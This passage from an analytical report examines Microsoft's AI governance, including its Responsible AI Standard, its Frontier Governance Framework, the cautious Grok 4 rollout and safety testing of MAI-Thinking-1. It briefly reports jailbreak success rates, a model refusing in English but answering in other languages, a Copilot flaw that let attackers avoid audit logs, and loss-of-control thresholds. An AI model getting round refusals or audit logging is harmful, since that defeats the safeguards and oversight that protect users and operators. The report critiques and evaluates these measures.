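Each has core requirements that always apply and "scenario" requirements that apply only in certain cases, such as frontier models or agents. A team must first establish which abilities or uses trigger the scenario requirements, so capability now helps determine which requirements apply, as it did not in 2022. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) says that systems with the strongest cyber capabilities face some of the company's most rigorous measures. For frontier models, the scenario requirements lead teams to the same expectations as the Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft's separate policy on severe risks.

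Another scenario covers the sort of behaviour that made Bing Chat notorious. A new Sensitive Interactions Policy requires teams to prevent chatbots from acting too much like people and to help users avoid becoming emotionally entangled with them.

The redesign fixes the most obvious mismatch between the Standard and Microsoft's policy on capability scaling, but it came almost three years after Microsoft published the policy. Microsoft's outline of the redesign leaves open whether a team that misses its release criteria can still launch with a plan to fix the problem later, as version 2 allowed.

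### Outside checks

Most of this evidence comes from Microsoft. The broadest outside check is certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An independent auditor certified Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2025, and the certificates now also cover GitHub Copilot and Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI developers. Certification is good evidence that Microsoft has a working system for managing risk, but much weaker evidence that a particular product is safe or that its reviewers made the right decision.

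Other outsiders have tested products directly. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tried to make Microsoft's image generator Designer illustrate false political stories, and 12% of the 275 images it produced were problematic. Microsoft improved the filters, reran the prompts that had caused trouble and reported a figure of 3.6%. The second result is less impressive than it looks because Microsoft did the retest itself and already knew the prompts.

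By 2026 Microsoft was working with ten firms on general AI risks and with eight firms and government institutes on severe risks, such as biological weapons. It also had testing agreements with the American and British AI institutes. These testers look for dangers in the technology and do not audit whether Microsoft follows its Standard.

Outsiders also find flaws that the reviews miss. External researchers found, for example, that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in a customer's audit log. Microsoft fixed the flaw, searched more than 90 million security logs and reported finding no evidence that anyone had been harmed.

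### Grok on Azure

The best independently reported case of a review slowing a release concerns Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Warren (2025) reported in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, an article for The Verge, that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pushed earlier in 2025 to get the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and then Grok 3 onto Azure quickly. Microsoft was more careful with Grok 4. Its red team tested the model throughout July, according to TechStory. Çıtak (2025), in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*, relayed The Verge's report that the findings were "ugly" and that Microsoft chose a private preview for selected customers instead of a full launch.

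The delay was short. Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all its customers after the preview, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*. *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) dates the model's arrival to September 2025 and its full commercial release to February 2026.

There is good evidence that the preview existed, but the account of the red team's findings comes only from The Verge. Bad publicity may also have influenced Microsoft, because the Grok chatbot had praised Hitler on Musk's social network X that July. Even so, the red team's results reportedly changed Microsoft's plans for a model that its chief executive had strong commercial reasons to want.

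A model can do worse than others in Microsoft's safety review and still go on sale with a warning and some conditions, as later versions of Grok did. Microsoft's *Grok 4.3*, a catalogue entry for customers, reports that the company's own evaluation found the model "less safe than other models" it offered in the same way. Grok 4.3 was more likely to produce hateful, sexual or violent content and easier to jailbreak. Microsoft's *Grok-4.20 Reasoning* reports the same finding about another version. Microsoft requires customers using that version to apply safety instructions and a content filter, but warns that these "will probably not mitigate all the risks".

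## Microsoft's published capability thresholds and the models it trains itself

Microsoft first published capability thresholds in its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025, more than fifteen months after the Bletchley document. The framework covers models that Microsoft trains itself. These models mattered little to its business in 2023 but have since begun to replace OpenAI's models in some products.

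### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 Microsoft and fifteen other AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises tied to a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which those risks became intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The UK government had asked for much the same thing in 2023, but Microsoft had not offered it.

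Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) grew out of these promises. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists it among twelve such policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under the framework's first version, Microsoft tracked three abilities: helping someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; helping someone carry out highly destructive cyberattacks; and doing expert-level work, including AI research, without human help.

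### From screening to release

Microsoft starts by screening its most advanced models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. They cover six general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use, which Microsoft treats as early signs of the dangerous abilities. A benchmark normally qualifies only if the best models score below 70% on it, since a test that every strong model passes can't pick out a stronger one. Microsoft screens each model during pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from text), after pre-training, and before release, then at least every six months.

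A model that shows "frontier capabilities" goes on to a deeper assessment. Testers now look for the dangerous abilities themselves and try to get the model's best performance, for example by connecting it to tools or fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose). They are supposed to put in as much effort as a realistic attacker could. They also consider how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including models that anyone can download.

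Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical on each ability. The scale for autonomy runs as follows:

- Low: a few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour
- Medium: software tasks worth a few hours of human work, with a person stepping in when something complicated goes wrong
- High: general tasks worth several days of human work, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level
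- Critical: the whole of AI research and development, at a fraction of what human researchers cost

Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium under its ordinary rules, but a model rated high or critical needs more safeguards. At the high level, security has to withstand most criminal hacking groups and insiders, so Microsoft encrypts the model's weights and limits who can access them. To prevent misuse, Microsoft trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitors how customers use it, and may release it first to a small group of trusted users.

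Microsoft then rates the model again with the safeguards in place and releases it only if every rating is low or medium. If Microsoft can't reduce a risk enough, it "will pause development and deployment" until it can. The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Staff have to show them that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the benefits outweigh it, and that Microsoft can release the model securely.

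This supplies most of what the 2023 section lacked, including a limit on risk and a condition for pausing. Much still depends on the second rating, which refusal training can lower without removing any of the model's knowledge. If attackers can get around the refusals, the rating is too low. Microsoft provides for internal audit and board oversight, but nobody outside the company has a say in the decision.

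### Flexible thresholds and an outside score

The thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks are vaguer than the scale for autonomy. Most of the high and critical levels depend on whether a model gives someone "meaningful uplift", which Microsoft does not quantify. Two biologists could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed such a threshold, which is what the UK government had wanted to avoid.

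Microsoft says qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while the science of assessing these risks is young. This is reasonable. A score on a biology test is a poor guide to whether someone could make a weapon, since much of the difficulty lies in laboratory work, and Microsoft would have to keep replacing the test as models improved. But Microsoft promised to publish each model's risk classification, and uncertainty about where to set the thresholds doesn't justify keeping that classification private.

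Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve companies' policies, including Microsoft's, for the nonprofit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs that process. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

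These marks are far below the 75% that Cambridge reviewers gave Microsoft in 2023, but SaferAI judged the companies by the standards of industries that have managed lethal risks for decades. A better comparison is the 51% that a company would earn by adopting the best practice already in use at any of the twelve. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while so much is uncertain, but they object that outsiders can't predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its commitments. Like the Cambridge reviewers, they scored written commitments, not practice.

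### The 2026 revision

Microsoft revised its *Frontier Governance Framework* a year later, after the EU, California and New York had settled their rules for frontier models. The new version's compute figures are in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training a model.

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked abilities | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
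| Abilities with thresholds | Three | Three |
| Models to screen | Any that Microsoft builds for frontier capabilities or expects to have them, and any with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training | Any within the scope of frontier laws such as those of the EU, California and New York, and any that Microsoft substantially fine-tunes |
| Repeat screening | At least every six months | At least every six months |
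| Repeat deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to a deployed model's risk |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of changes | "Where appropriate" | Within 30 days, if material |

The two new abilities are loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and harmful manipulation, in which a model distorts beliefs or behaviour at scale. Microsoft is still researching how to test for both and how much risk to accept. Until it decides, neither has a stated threshold that would block a release, although the general promise to pause could still apply. Microsoft AI, the company's own AI division, says in *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* that its models "must remain subordinate technologies under human control". The framework gives no standard for checking that a model meets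 this aim.

Microsoft's new screening rule should cover smaller training runs than the old one, because the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Microsoft's old threshold. But Microsoft dropped its commitment to screen any model it expected to have frontier capabilities, however little compute went into training it.

It also dropped the definition of "frontier capabilities", the term that still determines which models get the deeper assessment. The old definition required performance beyond the existing frontier, so a model that only matched its rivals would not have qualified, even if they were all dangerous. The new version removes that loophole and leaves Microsoft to decide what the term means.

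The change to the deeper assessments appears to weaken the policy, because a model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights as people build better tools around it. Microsoft's six-monthly screening is meant to detect this, which makes the change less serious. Some other changes are improvements. Experts from outside the development team now decide when to bring in external evaluators, and Microsoft commits to reporting serious incidents to regulators as appropriate.

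The revision includes a helpful change log, but in it Microsoft describes the move away from six-monthly assessments as "adjusting the cadence" to match industry standards and does not mention that the assessments may become less frequent.

The new laws could make the framework partly enforceable. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework. It is unclear what would count as a violation, though, and a promise as vague as assessing a model "as appropriate" would be hard to break.

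### OpenAI's models and the fine-tuning rule

In the 2026 version, Microsoft says the framework governs "first party frontier model development at Microsoft". It therefore doesn't cover OpenAI models that Microsoft sells through Azure or builds into Copilot, unless Microsoft substantially fine-tunes them. Microsoft's wider responsible AI programme still applies to these models, but the limits on their dangerous capabilities are those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and whatever the two companies agreed in their unpublished joint thresholds.

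The published thresholds therefore don't fill the gap in Microsoft's 2023 section on capability scaling, which was mostly about OpenAI's models.

Fine-tuning counts as substantial if it uses more than a third as much compute as the base model. If the base model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, Microsoft would have to screen the result once tuning had used more than 10^25 FLOP. Where another company doesn't disclose the base model's compute, Microsoft assumes 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold for tuning is about 3.3 × 10^24. This default is cautious for a very large model. If the actual figure were 10^26 FLOP, the default would trigger screening at a tenth of the compute that the ordinary rule requires.

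Few products are likely to reach even the lower threshold. The second phase of training for Microsoft's own MAI-Thinking-1 used 3.55 trillion tokens (fragments of words) but took only about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a quarter of the default. Adapting an OpenAI model to a customer's documents would normally take far less. The rule also measures only the amount of training, but a little fine-tuning can be enough to undo a model's refusals.

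### MAI-Thinking-1

The MAI models, which Microsoft's AI division trains, are the ones the framework clearly can cover. They are becoming more important to the company. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that Microsoft was using them for some features that had relied on OpenAI and Anthropic.

On 2 June 2026, Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. Its technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), places it among the strongest models of its size but behind the best models overall. Human raters preferred its answers to those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 49% to 45%, but preferred those of the larger Claude Opus 4.6 by 52% to 43%.

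It is unclear whether the framework required Microsoft to screen this model. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the model's active parameters (the weights it uses for each token) times the number of training tokens. For MAI-Thinking-1 that is 6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion, or about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat below the EU's threshold of 10^25. But this estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, the later phase of training by trial and reward, whose largest job ran on 4,864 chips, so the total could be on either side of the threshold. Microsoft put the model on the EU market on 12 August, according to its *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026).

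The public safety documents don't settle the matter. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives no risk rating and doesn't mention the framework. Several of its fields, including the one for the acceptable use policy, read "The provider has not supplied this information", even though Microsoft is the provider. For safety, the card refers readers to the technical report, whose safety testing chapters don't give a low-to-critical rating either.

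Those chapters do describe a good deal of testing. Microsoft AI measured how often the model handled harmful requests safely and how often it refused harmless ones. The model balanced the two better than Sonnet 4.6 in five of eight categories, with some of its largest gains on questions about weapons of mass destruction. Testers also tried about 9,500 jailbreak prompts. Simple tricks worked 4.4% of the time and attacks that adapted to the model's answers worked 26.8%, close to the results for rival models.

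Internal red teamers ran more than 2,170 scenarios, each five to ten conversational turns long, over fifteen rounds. Attacks on the top-priority problems succeeded about 22% less often against the final candidate than before the fixes. The red teamers worked mainly in English and did not test the model while it was using tools as an agent. Microsoft's customer catalogue page, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), accordingly warns that Microsoft has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous use on untrusted material without human oversight or other controls.

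Microsoft's central AI Red Team and outside vendors tested the model separately. They found that an automated method of refining attacks worked well against it, and that it refused some questions in English but answered them in Yoruba, Khmer and other languages. Microsoft AI retrained the model and reported large improvements on both problems.

These tests mostly measure whether a model refuses, whereas the framework's first rating depends on what the model could do if someone got past its refusals. Microsoft AI declared structured tests of dangerous capabilities and uplift "out of scope for this release". The framework would have required such tests if screening had shown frontier capabilities. Outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft concluded that the model fell outside the law's scope, screened it and found nothing that called for further testing, or failed to follow the framework.

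Some of the published benchmark results, such as a score of 52.8% on a hard set of software engineering tasks, are the kind the screening would use, though Microsoft AI did not present them that way. They suggest that the model was not close to doing "the vast majority of coding tasks" at expert level.

Microsoft's practice is easier to compare with its 2023 commitment to build up independent testing of its own models. Independent testers examined MAI-Thinking-1, including for cyber misuse, but the promised tests for dangerous capabilities were missing. Microsoft could reply that the commitment covered only "highly capable" models, not a mid-sized one behind the frontier. That defence has some force because stronger models were already on sale. Lack of capacity is a weaker excuse, because by 2026 Microsoft had outside partners for testing severe risks.

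### Newer MAI models

The question of scope should be easier to answer for MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft AI (2026) announced in October. Microsoft pre-trained it in 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. The main training run for MAI-Thinking-1 took about three weeks on roughly 8,000 of the same chips, judging by the delays that Microsoft AI reported. MAI-Base-2 therefore used about three and a half times as much chip time. At the same efficiency, its pre-training would have taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold. If that estimate is right and Microsoft plans to offer the model in Europe, the company should already have screened it during pre-training and again afterwards.

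Microsoft's smaller models may be a harder test of the framework. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (17 November 2026) introduced MAI Cyber 2 Flash, which beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. Microsoft offers it for defence, but attackers could also use its ability to find flaws in software. A published cyber rating would be more informative for this model than for any other in the range.

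A model that cheap to run may well have been trained with too little compute to fall under the frontier laws, in which case the 2026 framework would not require Microsoft to screen it. Under the 2025 version, Microsoft would at least have had to ask whether it expected the model to have frontier capabilities. The stricter cyber measures in the 2026 Responsible AI Standard could still apply to the model, but Microsoft has not published thresholds for them.
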